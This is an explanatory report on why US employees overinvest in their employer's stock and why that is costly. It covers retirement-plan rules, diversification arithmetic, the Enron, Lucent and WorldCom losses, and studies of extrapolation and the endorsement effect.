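# Employees' overinvestment in and optimism about their own employer's stock

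## Employer stock and the cost of holding too much of it

Employer stock means shares of the company a person works for. In the United States, much of it is held in 401(k) plans, workplace retirement accounts in which employees usually choose the investments and bear the gains and losses. According to portfolio theory, someone whose salary already depends on one company should own little or none of its stock, but many employees own a great deal. Mitchell and Utkus (2002), in *The Role of Company Stock in Defined Contribution Plans*, estimated that about 23 million Americans belonged to retirement plans that offered employer stock. Nearly 11 million of them kept more than a fifth of their account in it, and 5.3 million more than three fifths. Many investment advisers recommend holding no more than 10% to 20% in any single company, according to Purcell (2003), in *Employer Stock in Retirement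 Plans*, a report for the US Congress that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron.

### How employees come to hold it

Some employees choose to hold employer stock. A 401(k) plan offers a menu of funds, which may include employer stock, and employees may direct their discretionary contributions to any of them. In a traditional pension, the employer promises a benefit and must make up any shortfall, and US law limits employer stock to 10% of the pension's assets. Congress never extended that limit to 401(k) plans.

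Other employees receive the stock through the match, the employer's contribution to the account, which some companies pay in cash and others in their own shares. In a typical case described by Brown, Liang and Weisbenner (2004) in *401(k) Matching Contributions in Company Stock*, the employee saves 6% of salary and the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar. If the employer pays that match in its own stock, a third of the employee's new retirement saving goes into one company before the employee has chosen anything. In their sample, drawn from company filings mostly from the 1990s, about 39% of the yearly observations came from plans that required the whole match to be in employer stock.

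Some retirement plans restricted when employees could sell their employer stock. Mitchell and Utkus collected surveys from 2001 of plans that directed the employer's contributions into employer stock. Between 34% and 40% of these plans barred employees from selling those shares before a certain age, and another 12% to 21% barred sales until the employee left the company. An employee stock ownership plan, a type of retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's shares, could make employees wait to sell until they had reached age 55 and completed ten years of service.

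Outside retirement accounts, employees commonly acquire employer stock in three ways. An employee stock purchase plan (ESPP) lets them buy it through payroll deductions, usually at a discount. A stock option gives them the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which is worth doing only if the share's value is above that price. A share grant gives them the share itself, typically after some years of service. Companies once kept options and grants mostly for managers, but many now also give them to rank-and-file employees (everyone below the executives and directors who must report their trades). Employees of a private company may have no market in which to sell their shares. They then depend on a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some shares to investors or to the company. If the company lists on a stock exchange, there is usually a lock-up period during which existing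 holders may sell only some of their shares or none.

### Overinvestment and optimism

Employees are overinvested in their employer's stock if their portfolio is too concentrated given their other wealth, job and tolerance for loss. They are optimistic about the stock if they think better of it than the evidence warrants. Overinvestment and optimism often occur together, but either can occur alone.

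The amount of employer stock an employee holds is weak evidence of what they think of the company, and vice versa. For example, a warehouse worker might receive her employer's match in shares she can't sell until she is 55. She is overinvested, even though she thinks the company is ordinary and would sell the shares now if the plan let her. An engineer at another firm might be sure, with little evidence, that the share price will double within a year, but hold no stock because he is buying a house and sells every share on the day he receives it.

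Researchers have offered five main explanations for why employees hold so much of their employer's stock. Employees may expect its past returns to continue, although past returns are a poor guide to future ones (extrapolation). They may prefer the stock, or judge it safer, because they know the company (familiarity bias). They may hold it out of attachment to their employer, regardless of any expected gain (loyalty). They may leave their holdings as a default or a past choice set them (inertia). Or they may know something about the company's prospects that the share price does not yet reflect (private information).

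Extrapolation and familiarity bias make employees optimistic about their employer's stock. Loyalty and inertia can lead them to hold a lot of it without any false belief. Private information is the only one of these explanations in which their optimism is correct, and even then they would have to be very optimistic to justify a large holding, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Risk without extra return

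A company's shares can fall because the whole economy is doing badly or because of something particular to that company, such as a failed product, a lawsuit or accounting fraud. Risk that is particular to one company is called idiosyncratic risk. In a portfolio of several hundred companies, the good and bad luck of individual companies largely cancels out. Because investors can remove this risk at little cost, they earn no extra return, on average, for bearing it. Someone who holds a single stock bears all of its risk but is rewarded only for the market-wide part. *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation* (Meulbroek, 2001) starts from this point.

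*Analysis of Public ESOP Companies Looks at Risk of Large Stock Value Losses*, a summary from the National Center for Employee Ownership, reports that the chance of a listed company with an employee stock ownership plan losing at least half its value ranged from 5.6% to 22.6%, depending on the year. The underlying study followed such companies over two five-year periods between 1999 and 2009.

Employees who hold their employer's stock can lose savings and income at the same time, because the troubles that lower a share price also bring layoffs, frozen pay and cancelled bonuses. Economists treat future earnings as an asset, human capital, and part of that asset already depends on the employer. Ramaswamy (2002), in *Company Stock and Pension Plan Diversification*, therefore questions tilting the retirement account any further towards employer stock. Long-serving staff, whose skills may fit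 one company best, have the strongest reason to hold less, but they may also feel the most loyalty, as Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004) remark in *Employees' Investment Decisions about Company Stock*.

### What a dollar of employer stock is worth to its holder

Economists express the cost using the certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person would accept in place of a risky one. To calculate it, they need a measure of how much the person dislikes risk. They usually assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude to gambling a given fraction of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. The number g measures the strength of this risk aversion. Someone with g = 2 is indifferent to an even bet between doubling all their wealth and losing a third of it.

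Suppose that such a person holds one stock for T years instead of the whole market, and that both have the same expected return. Write s1 for the volatility of the stock (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) and s2 for that of the market. With the textbook assumption that returns are lognormal, a dollar growing at an expected rate m has a certainty equivalent of exp(mT − g s²T/2). Dividing the stock's figure by the market's removes m, and what remains is the worth of a dollar of the stock relative to a dollar in the market:

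exp(−g(s1² − s2²)T/2)

If g is 2, the stock's volatility is 36%, the market's is 18% and the period is ten years, the difference between the squared volatilities is 0.1296 − 0.0324 = 0.0972. Multiplying this by gT/2 = 10 gives 0.972. The exponential of −0.972 is about 0.38, so a dollar of employer stock is worth about 38 cents to this person. Using simulations, Brennan and Torous (1999) also found in *Individual Decision Making and Investor Welfare* that the costs of poor diversification can be very high.

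A single stock can have the same expected return as the market and still leave most holders well behind, because a few very large gains pull up its average. With the volatilities above, the stock's median outcome after ten years is only about 61% of the market's.

The formula squares the volatilities because the cost of a risk grows faster than its size. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) illustrates this with coin flips, where a person should ask for four times the payment to take a bet twice as large. By the same rule, a small holding of employer stock costs little and a large one costs a great deal. The table applies the formula, again with g = 2 and ten years, to someone who keeps a fixed share of wealth in employer stock and the rest in the market. It assumes that the stock moves one for one with the market apart from its idiosyncratic risk.

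| Share of wealth in employer stock | Loss, as a share of total wealth | Worth of each dollar of employer stock | Yearly return above the market that would justify the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 cents | 1.9 points |
| 25% | 6% | 76 cents | 4.9 points |
| 50% | 22% | 57 cents | 9.7 points |
| 100% | 62% | 38 cents | 19.4 points |

The last column shows how optimistic an employee would have to be to justify their holding. An employee who has thought it through and puts a quarter of their wealth in employer stock must expect it to beat the market by nearly five percentage points a year for a decade. Few professional investors would claim that about any stock. An employee who holds half or more either is extraordinarily optimistic about the company or, more likely, has never done the calculation.

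The top row is consistent with *Employee stock ownership and diversification* (Markowitz, Blasi and Kruse, 2010), which concluded that a small to moderate holding adds relatively little to a portfolio's risk, even when the company's shares are much more volatile than a diversified fund. Brennan and Torous found that as few as five randomly chosen stocks, in equal amounts, could serve an investor as well as the market, but that result depends on the higher returns that small firms earned in their data. Without those higher returns, the formula values a dollar spread over five such stocks at about 82 cents, still far more than 38 cents.

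### Meulbroek's method

The value of g is arguably a guess, and the ten-year figure depends on it, rising to 61 cents with g = 1 and dropping to 14 cents with g = 4. Meulbroek (2005), in *Company Stock in Pension Plans*, avoids having to choose g by asking what a diversified investor could have earned for taking the same amount of risk.

Meulbroek measures this cost using the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the safe interest rate divided by volatility. Suppose the market returns six points a year more than the safe rate, with a volatility of 18%. An investor who can tolerate a volatility of 36% could borrow to hold twice as much of the market and expect twelve points above the safe rate. The owner of a single stock with the same 36% volatility expects only six. Compounded over ten years, that gap means the stock would have to sell at about 55 cents on the dollar to match the leveraged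 portfolio's expected return. Meulbroek estimates this kind of discount, the price cut that would raise the Sharpe ratio of the employee's whole portfolio to the market's. The discount grows with the holding period and with the share of wealth in the stock, according to a discussion of her work in the Dutch economics journal ESB (2002).

Meulbroek estimated that employer stock is worth 42% less than its market value to an employee who keeps a quarter of their assets in it. She found significant losses even at levels of ownership that would have met the limits Congress was then considering. Her earlier paper applied the method to managers with all their wealth in the firm. Such managers would value their stock options at 70% of market value at the average New York Stock Exchange company, and at 53% at fast-growing internet companies.

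Her 58 cents is lower than the 76 cents in the table for the same share of wealth. The two estimates use different measures and inputs, and either a more volatile stock or a higher reward for market risk would lower hers. Both show a loss of roughly the same size, and we shouldn't expect them to match more closely than that.

Meulbroek's calculation does not depend on employees' taste for risk, so her conclusion also applies to bold ones. She wrote that those who want to "swing for the fences" should diversify and then borrow to reach the risk they want. This is sound in theory but hard to do, since an ordinary saver cannot easily borrow inside a 401(k) plan. Without borrowing, the saver cannot get the twelve points in the example, so the true sacrifice is smaller. But employer stock still adds risk without paying more, on average, than the market fund.

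### What the figures assume, and what would lower the cost

The 38 cents figure applies to someone with all their wealth in one stock, no other income and no way to sell for ten years. Hardly anyone fits this exactly, and the most important difference is other wealth. Poterba, Rauh and colleagues (2003), in *Utility Evaluation of Risk in Retirement Saving Accounts*, simulated the retirement savings of 759 American households and found that the cost of holding shares of any sort depended heavily on what else the household had: Social Security, a traditional pension, savings outside the plan. An account that is half employer stock is a modest risk for a person with a paid-off house and a pension, but for a person with nothing else it is close to the case in the third row of the table. Ramaswamy concedes that an employee's savings as a whole may be diversified when the 401(k) plan is not, but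 found little evidence of this.

The ten-year figure depends heavily on the stock's volatility. It is 38 cents at a volatility of 36%, 74 cents at 25%, and less than 4 cents at 60%, a level that young companies can reach.

Freedom to sell reduces the loss by shortening the holding period, T. A dollar of stock held for one year is worth 91 cents to the employee, so one who can sell at any time and does so soon gives up little. A purchase discount also offsets the loss. An employee who pays 85 cents for a dollar of stock comes out ahead by selling at once. Even with all their wealth in the stock, they can hold it for about a year and eight months before the loss from risk exceeds the discount. A match in employer stock is an extreme case, since the employee pays nothing for it. If a matched dollar of stock is worth 38 cents to the employee, they gain 38 cents, and they lose only in comparison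 with the cash the employer might have paid instead.

Brown and colleagues make the best case for matching contributions in employer stock. The companies that make them tend to have less volatile shares and a lower risk of bankruptcy, and more often provide a traditional pension as well. In their simulations, workers with enough tolerance for risk did better with a match in employer stock than at a company that let them choose how to invest it. Much of the advantage arose because many workers given the choice leave their savings in a low-yielding money market fund, while stock has a higher expected return. When they cut the assumed reward for holding shares in half, far fewer workers preferred the match in stock. Brown and colleagues compare employer stock with the portfolio people tend to end up with, whereas Meulbroek compares it with the best portfolio a person could hold. A broad stock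 fund as the default would give workers the same benefit without concentrating their savings in one company.

However, two omissions make the formula understate the cost. It leaves out the employee's job, which matters for anyone whose salary and savings would be lost together. It also leaves out bankruptcy, because it assumes that prices move smoothly and lognormally, so a share never reaches zero. For a person with g of 1 or more and all their wealth in one stock, any chance of losing everything, however small, reduces the certainty equivalent to zero.

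## The collapse of Enron, Lucent and WorldCom shares in retirement accounts

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, ranked seventh on the *Fortune* list of the largest US companies in 2001. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December of that year, and its shares became worthless. Employees with all their retirement savings in the stock lost everything, an outcome that the formula in the previous section leaves out. Shares in Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, and WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, also lost nearly all their value between 2000 and 2002. The three cases differ in why the price fell and in what employees could have known, and Enron's is by far the best documented.

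### What Enron employees held

Enron's main retirement plan was a 401(k). Employees could save up to 15% of base pay in it and choose among about 20 funds, including one that held Enron stock. According to *Form 11-K* for 2000, the plan's annual report to the US securities regulator, the company generally added 50 cents for each dollar an employee saved before tax, up to 6% of base pay. Nearly all of this match went into Enron stock, and employees couldn't move it to other funds until age 50. They could sell shares bought with their own contributions at any time.

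A second plan, an employee stock ownership plan, held almost nothing but Enron shares. It covered service between 1987 and 1994 and took no new members after that, according to *Private Pensions* (Walker, 2002), testimony by the head of Congress's audit agency. Enron also had a conventional pension plan, which held no Enron stock at the end of 2000 and was federally insured.

On 31 December 2000, Enron stock made up $1.316 billion of the 401(k) plan's $2.135 billion in net assets, or 62%, up from 46% a year earlier. The proportion rose because the share price went up, adding $665 million, and not because employees rushed to buy. Over the year, $97 million of new money went into the plan's stock funds (the Enron fund and a tiny one for a former subsidiary), while $200 million left them in benefit payments. Transfers between these funds and the rest of the plan almost cancelled out. The plan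 had paid $355 million for the Enron shares it held at the end of the year, so almost three quarters of their value was gain that employees had not cashed in.

### How much of it they chose

Employees themselves bought 89% of the Enron stock in the 401(k) plan, according to a much-repeated estimate by Enron that appeared in the *New York Times*. *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2002), a Congressional Research Service paper, credited the figure to Enron. A House committee memo credited it to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted in *Enron Hearings to Consider Enron Impact* (2002), an article in the retirement-plan trade publication PLANSPONSOR. Senator Susan Collins introduced the same figure with the words "I am told" at the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Retirement Insecurity* (2002). All three sources therefore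 rest on one estimate by a company whose employees were suing it over their losses.

The plan's filing doesn't separate matched shares from the rest, so it can't confirm the estimate that they made up 11% of the holding. Its figures for 2000 are consistent with that estimate, since the plan bought $209 million of Enron common stock that year and the match can explain at most $20 million of that, or 9%. But matched shares may well have been more than 11% of the total. Eleven percent of the holding was worth about $145 million, which is only seven years of matching at the 2000 rate. Enron's price more than quadrupled in the five years before the scandal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Betting It All on Company Stock Is Risky Business*, so older matched shares would have been worth several times what Enron had contributed. Whether they exceeded 11% depends on how long Enron had been matching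 in stock and how many employees had left with their shares.

This uncertainty makes only a small difference. Without the match, Enron stock still makes up 59% of what remains in the plan, or 56% if the match was twice as large as Enron estimated. Mitchell and Utkus, whose estimates of employer stock opened this report, likewise told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that employees' voluntary decisions caused much of the problem.

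But employees mostly reached 62% by keeping shares that had gone up, so "bought" is a misleading word for what most of them did. In 2000, they put 28% of their new contributions into the stock funds, less than half the proportion already in their accounts. They also moved about $56 million from the stock ownership plan into the 401(k) plan that year, and at least $44 million of it went into the stock funds. Enron's estimate may have counted those shares as purchases, although employees had originally received them as a benefit. If we include the stock ownership plan, which held another $1 billion, employees had bought only about half of the Enron stock in their retirement accounts.

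An employee could become overinvested in Enron without buying any shares. Gary Kemper, a maintenance foreman in Oregon, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was too conservative to put his own contributions into Enron stock. But he kept the shares Enron contributed as a match, even after he turned 50 and could have sold them, because he was enjoying the rise in price. He lost nearly $200,000.

### What employees heard in 2001

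Enron's shares reached $90.56 in August 2000 and ended that year at about $83. The table shows their price up to the bankruptcy. Most of the prices come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint for ERISA Violations*, a lawsuit under the federal law on workplace retirement plans against Enron and the people who ran its plans.

| Date in 2001 | Event | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | *Fortune* publishes "Is Enron overpriced?" | $70.11 |
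| 12 March | First trading day after a video deal with Blockbuster ends | $61.27 |
| 16 August | Two days after chief executive Jeffrey Skilling resigns | $36.85 |
| 16 October | Enron announces a quarterly loss of $618 million | $33.84 |
| 22 October | Enron discloses an inquiry by the securities regulator | $20.65 |
| 26 October | Trading freeze in the retirement plans begins after the close | $15.40 |
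| 8 November | Enron says it will restate four and a half years of accounts | $8.41 |
| 13 November | The 401(k) plan reopens | $9.98 |
| 3 December | First trading day after the bankruptcy filing | $0.40 |

On the day Skilling resigned, Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, assured employees that he had "never felt better about the prospects for the company". On 26 September, with the stock at $27, he called the shares an incredible bargain and said that the third quarter looked great. Twenty days later, Enron reported its $618 million loss for that quarter.

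By then Sherron Watkins, a vice president and accountant, had written to Lay in August that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", and the two had met on 22 August. So someone inside Enron did have private information that was bad for the stock, but rank-and-file employees had no access to it. They could see a falling share price and press reports that outsiders couldn't make sense of Enron's accounts. That was reason enough to hold less of the stock, although it didn't show that the company would fail within months.

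Congressional investigators put much of the blame on management. After reviewing more than a hundred boxes of Enron's documents and conducting 46 interviews, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2003) called a corporate culture that promoted employer stock an "overwhelming factor". They wrote that many rank-and-file employees lost their savings because they believed what top executives told them. Enron's spokesman denied that the company had encouraged employees to buy. There is strong evidence that it did, but the effect is harder to establish. Lay made his 2001 statements after the holding had reached 62%, so at most they explain why employees didn't sell.

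On balance, employees did not reduce their holdings of Enron stock as its price fell. At the start of 2001 the two plans held more than $2.1 billion of the stock, or about 25 million shares at the end-2000 price. On 1 November, after the price had fallen by more than four fifths, they still held 25 million shares, according to the Labor Department. Some employees must have sold, but new purchases and the company's matching contributions offset their sales.

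Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, had sold shares. According to Strope's *Ex-Enron Workers Assign Blame*, a financial adviser had pressed her to diversify, and her account fell from $800,000 to about half that. Tom Padgett, a lab analyst at a chemical plant, followed the executives' advice, and his $615,456 fell to less than $15,000. The two are hard to compare, though, because Olson was an executive and one of the few people Watkins had told.

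### The trading freeze

For part of this time, employees could not sell at all because Enron was changing the 401(k) plan's recordkeeper. Such a change normally requires a pause in trading while the records are transferred. The pause was originally scheduled for 26 September to 23 October, according to testimony reported in PLANSPONSOR's *A Change in Plans* (2002). In August Enron asked for other changes to the plan, and the pause was rescheduled for 26 October to 19 November.

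On 25 October, with the price collapsing, Enron asked whether it could shorten the freeze or postpone the whole change until January, but it went ahead. Lawyers had advised against treating current employees differently from retirees and former workers, and managers doubted that they could reach the retirees and former workers in time because an anthrax scare was disrupting the mail. A week later the plan's committee asked about stopping the process, but the assets had already moved, so it settled for reopening the plan early. The Joint Committee's staff found that Enron had legitimate reasons for changing the record keeper, but that members of the plan's committee had given little thought to the effect on employees until the freeze was under way.

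Reports disagree on how long the freeze lasted and how far Enron's share price fell during it. The *Los Angeles Times* reported four weeks, and PLANSPONSOR reported 13 business days. Enron's own figure, in PLANSPONSOR's *Company* (2001), was 10. The first blocked trading day was Monday 29 October and the plan reopened on Tuesday 13 November, so the freeze covered 11 weekdays. Reports of the price fall differ because some start from the last close before the freeze ($15.40) and others from the first close within it ($13.81). Some end on 12 November ($9.24) and others on the day the plan reopened ($9.98).

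An Enron employee who wanted to sell just before the freeze but sold just after it lost $5.42 a share, as the price fell from $15.40 to $9.98. That was about 7% of the total fall from the end of 2000 to the bankruptcy. About 82% of the fall came before the freeze and about 12% came after it. The original timetable would have helped little, since the price also dropped by more than $6 between 26 September and 22 October.

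Employees who were ready to sell in late October, however, saw their shares lose 35% of their remaining value during the freeze, and the Labor Department put the damage across both plans at over $150 million. The freeze also removed their last chance to sell for more than about $10. They could still sell near $10 when the plan reopened, and the shares did not fall to pennies until the end of November. Probably few employees would have sold during the 11 days of the freeze if they had been allowed to, given how little they had sold in the previous ten months. But the news in late October was far worse than anything before it, and trading in Enron shares on the open market had multiplied, so their earlier behavior may be a poor guide.

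### How many people lost how much

Costello (2001) wrote in *Company stock slams 401(k)s* that some 11,000 employees lost about $1 billion within six weeks in October and November. At the Senate hearing, Collins put the totals at 15,000 employees and $1.3 billion.

The best count of people in the 401(k) plan is 20,795 at the end of 2000, which a Labor Department official gave in PLANSPONSOR's *DoL Inquiry Focuses on Participant Trading Blackout*. It includes retirees and former employees, whom the lower counts may leave out. The stock ownership plan had 7,600 members, but many of them may also have been in the 401(k) plan, so we can't add the two figures.

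The 401(k) plan can't have lost $1 billion over those six weeks. It held the equivalent of about 16 million common shares at the end of 2000, so a fall from $33.84 to 40 cents a share would have meant a loss of roughly $530 million. Even both plans together, with 25 million shares, would have lost less than $850 million. Over the whole of 2001, the 401(k) plan lost about $1.3 billion on Enron stock, which matches Collins's figure, and the two plans together lost more than $2.1 billion.

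The 401(k) loss averages about $63,000 per member. The plan had paid about $17,000 of that for the shares, and the other $46,000 was unrealized gain. Losing that gain was still a real loss for most members, because they could have sold at $83 a share and kept the money.

### Lucent and WorldCom

Lucent's shares rose nearly eightfold after AT&T spun the company off in the mid-1990s, peaked at more than $80 in late 1999, and fell below $1 in 2002. Costello reported that the Lucent stock in the company's 401(k) plan had lost about $900 million by December 2001. Enron's 401(k) plan lost more, and Lucent employed far more people, so the average loss per employee was probably much smaller at Lucent. In the 2002 television report *401 (CHAOS)*, Solman said that Lucent workers had lost most or all of their retirement savings. This can be true only of those who had put nearly everything into the stock.

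Lucent made its matching contributions in its own stock, but it also offered 16 other funds and denied encouraging anyone to buy its shares. Employees who sued in July 2001 alleged that Lucent had encouraged them, according to *Prepared Statement of Professor Susan J. Stabile*, a law professor's testimony to the Senate (Stabile, 2002). Lucent's employees had more public warning than Enron's, because Lucent announced disappointing profits in January 2000 and dismissed its chief executive that October, while the whole telecommunications industry was shrinking.

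WorldCom's collapse involved both an industry slump and a fraud. Its shares traded above $60 in 1999 and had already dropped below $1 when the company admitted, in June 2002, that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. It filed for bankruptcy the following month. Employees could follow the decline in the newspaper, but few people knew about the false entries until a small team of internal auditors uncovered them in 2002.

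Purcell's 2003 report lists Lucent and WorldCom among nine companies, besides Enron, whose employees' retirement accounts shrank substantially, but it gives no amount for either. A WorldCom employee's loss depended largely on how much of their account was in the stock. Someone with a tenth of their account in it lost about a tenth of the account, and someone with 62%, as at Enron, would have lost about 62%.

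### Fraud, ordinary falls and plan rules

Fraud explains both why Enron's shares had been so expensive and why they went to zero. Honest accounts would have revealed the losses earlier, and the price might never have reached $83. Some of the wealth that employees lost in 2001 therefore existed only because of the fraud. Employees who bought near the top had no such gains and lost their own savings.

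Fraud doesn't explain why Enron's collapse ruined so many employees. Savers in a broad US stock fund also owned Enron, and they lost well under 1% of their money on it. Lucent's employees suffered large losses with much less wrongdoing. The securities regulator later charged Lucent with improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in 2000, but this was a small share of its yearly sales, and the company declined mostly because demand for its products collapsed.

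Plan rules caused part of the losses. In Enron's 401(k) plan, the ban on selling employer-matched shares before age 50 and the trading freeze together account for less than a fifth of the loss if Enron's estimate of the match is right, and less than a third if the match was twice as large. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that every employee would otherwise have sold. These limits don't apply to the stock ownership plan, whose design kept members almost entirely in Enron shares.

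Members of Enron's stock ownership plan also lost through a pension rule that few of them probably understood. Enron had deducted the value of their shares in the plan from the conventional pension they earned between 1987 and 1994. Between 1996 and 2000 it fixed this deduction permanently, using share prices at the time. The deduction remained after the shares became worthless, and the Joint Committee's staff concluded that many people therefore received less than they would have under the old arrangement.

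### Companies whose employees did well

The proportion of Enron's 401(k) assets held in its own stock, 62%, was high but not extraordinary. The Joint Committee cited a study of 219 large 401(k) plans in which 25 had more than 60% of their assets in employer stock. Purcell's 2002 paper listed 26 large companies where the proportion was above half, and it was higher than Enron's at 16 of them. Procter & Gamble had the highest, at 91.5%, while Coca-Cola had 81% and General Electric 77%. This weakens the case for the Joint Committee's emphasis on Enron's culture, unless many other large companies had a similar culture.

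Most of these employees had done well. Solman reported that Procter & Gamble, Coca-Cola and General Electric stock had paid off handsomely for past employees. A member of the public in the same programme said that clerks and secretaries at Microsoft had become millionaires because nobody stopped them from holding its shares. Only one of the 26 companies on Purcell's list, the energy company Williams, was also among the nine he named a year later for heavy losses. Neither list was a systematic sample, but the small overlap suggests that Enron and WorldCom were much worse than the usual case.

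Even successful companies' shares had some bad years. Procter & Gamble's fell from about $117 to as low as $56 before recovering to around $80, according to Fox News. At the low, an account with 91.5% in the stock had lost nearly half its value, with no fraud involved. Bob Gustafson, who retired from the company at 55, had been invested entirely in its shares. He blamed himself and said he hadn't thought the alternatives were as good, because the company "had been doing so great".

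A list of concentrated plans is also a biased sample, but in the opposite direction from a list of collapses, because it tends to include companies that have recently done well. When a share price rises, employer stock becomes a larger part of the account even if nobody buys any, as happened at Enron in 2000. When the price falls, the proportion shrinks and the company drops off the list. In Purcell's 2003 analysis of 278 mostly large firms, employer stock averaged 50% of plan assets where the shares had beaten the market over the previous three years, and 31% where they had not.

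Of all 278 firms, only 66 beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over those three years. This fits the earlier calculation that a single stock's median outcome falls well short of the market's. Total collapse is much rarer than trailing the index, but the earlier figures for companies with employee stock ownership plans show that a fall of half or more is a real danger. An employee at Procter & Gamble with 91.5% in its shares was taking that risk with more of their savings than the average employee at Enron.

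## What employees believe about their employer's stock

Company stock balances at firms like Enron and Procter & Gamble are weak evidence of what employees there believed, because much of the growth in those balances came from rising share prices rather than purchases. Employees' choices about where to invest new contributions are better evidence. Researchers have also asked employees directly what return they expect from the stock and how risky they think it is.

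### Contributions after good and bad decades

Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, was the first to study these choices closely. Using the 1993 filings of retirement plans at 136 S&P 500 companies, he compared each stock's past return with the proportion of discretionary contributions that employees put into it. On average they put in about a quarter. They put in 10.37% at the companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years and 39.70% at those whose shares had done best.

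Benartzi attributed this to extrapolation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had argued that people often judge how likely something is by how well it fits a pattern they have in mind. A company that has had ten good years fits the pattern of a successful company, so its employees overestimate the chance of an eleventh. But outside investors can see the same ten years, and the share price already reflects them.

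Huberman and Sengmueller (2004), in *Performance and Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans*, collected filings of their own and found almost exactly the same relationship in 1993. Over their whole sample, from 1991 to 1998, the relationship was about two fifths weaker. Companies that have had a very good decade may differ from others in ways unrelated to returns, such as how hard they promote their stock. But Huberman and Sengmueller also followed individual plans from year to year, and found that employees in the same plan put more into employer stock after good returns.

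### Why the latest year seemed not to matter

In Benartzi's data, the relationship between a company's past returns and its employees' investment in its stock was stronger the further back he measured returns, and the latest year's return hardly mattered. He concluded that employees look for a long track record before they invest. But it seems unlikely that many people look up ten years of returns when they fill in a benefits form, and inertia is a simpler explanation.

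Suppose that each year a different tenth of a company's employees choose their allocation to its stock and never change it again. They react only to the past year's return, in proportion to its size. After ten years, the company's average allocation is the average of their reactions to ten different years. If returns in different years are unrelated, it correlates perfectly with the ten-year return but has a correlation of only 0.32 (one divided by the square root of ten) with the latest year's return. A researcher with allocation data from a single year would wrongly conclude that each employee had considered ten years of returns instead of one.

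Huberman and Sengmueller found a similar pattern. When they entered each of the past ten years' returns separately, nearly every year seemed to matter about equally. When they controlled for plan members' contributions the year before, only the latest three years mattered.

In *Employee Investment Decisions about Company Stock*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2003) studied the individual decisions of 94,191 participants in the plans of three large companies. Employees who joined a plan after a year in which the stock had beaten the market put more of their first contributions into it. Among those who later changed their contributions, an increase was more likely after a good year for the stock. The latest return strongly influenced some employees, but more than 60% made no change in a given year.

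Employees extrapolate from one to three years of their employer's stock returns rather than ten. If anything, this makes the mistake worse, because luck affects a shorter record more.

Employees also responded more to gains than to losses. Huberman and Sengmueller estimate that a 20% gain in the stock over a year led employees to move about $1.30 into it the next year for every $100 in the plan. A 20% loss led them to move out only about 25 cents, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Enron's employees likewise held about as many shares after the price had fallen by four fifths as they had before.

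Rebalancing partly offsets extrapolation. When employer stock's share of the plan rose by ten percentage points, employees moved about $2.60 out of the stock for every $100 in the plan, undoing roughly a quarter of the rise.

The two studies conflict on how employees move money they have already saved. Choi and colleagues call employees contrarian, meaning that they sell after high returns. Their estimates support this only for rises in the whole stock market, after which employees shifted from employer stock into other shares. When the employer's stock beat the market, employees were neither more nor less likely to trade into it. Huberman and Sengmueller studied 153 plans and found that employees moved savings into the stock after it had done well. Their result probably describes large companies better, because employees at the three companies Choi and colleagues studied held only about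 18% of their accounts in employer stock, versus 24% in comparable plans.

### Whether employees knew something

If employees bought heavily because of private information, their companies' stock should have gone on to outperform that of companies whose employees bought less. But Benartzi found that contributions to employer stock did not predict its later returns. Huberman and Sengmueller repeated the test on about 1,000 yearly observations and found that neither the level of contributions and transfers nor the change from the year before predicted returns.

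Their estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. If members of one company's plan put 40% of their contributions into employer stock and members of another's put in 10%, the first company's stock is estimated to return 0.03 percentage points less than the second's over the next year, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. After an adjustment for the stock's recent returns, the first company's stock is estimated to return about one point more, and the top of the range is just under four points.

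By the formula in the first section, an employee who raises employer stock from 10% to 40% of their wealth needs about 5.8 percentage points of extra return a year to justify it, which is above the top of the range. But if the retirement account holds only half of the employee's wealth, the required extra return halves to 2.9 points, and the estimates are consistent with an advantage of that size.

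The test also uses the average for a whole plan, so it could miss a few well-informed employees who buy at the right moments. And because employees are slow to change their contributions, this year's figure mostly reflects choices from earlier years. By contrast, employees' purchases through ESPPs do predict returns somewhat.

In a later study, David Blanchett of the research firm Morningstar estimated that a portfolio with 50% in employer stock had trailed by an average of 3.75% a year, according to NCEO's *Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans Associated with Poorer Company Performance*. The result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. BenefitsPRO (2013) reported that Blanchett attributed it to a tilt towards large companies and towards shares that move less than the market. The study is therefore weak evidence that employees buy at bad times, but it doesn't suggest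 that they buy at good ones.

### The endorsement effect

Employees also seem to treat a match in employer stock as advice to buy more of it. In Benartzi's sample, they put 29% of their own contributions into employer stock when the match was in stock and 18% when it was in cash, whereas someone who wanted to limit their risk would buy less when the match was already in stock.

An employee who saves $100, receives a $50 match in cash and wants a fifth of the total in employer stock would buy $30 of it. If her employer switches the match to stock, she already has $50 of it, more than she wanted, and should put none of her own money in. Employees do not behave this way. Benartzi suggests that they read a match in stock as a sign that the company thinks the stock is a good investment, which economists call the endorsement effect.

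He tested the idea with small follow-up surveys. In one, 45% of participants said they would put more of their own money into an international stock fund if their employer introduced a match invested entirely in that fund. In another, only 3% of people who received no match said they would put less of their own money into stocks if their employer offered a match invested in a diversified stock fund.

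The questions were hypothetical, and people often act differently with real money. But the choice of an international fund was clever. Employees have no loyalty to such a fund and no special familiarity with it, so they have few reasons to want more of it except that their employer chose it.

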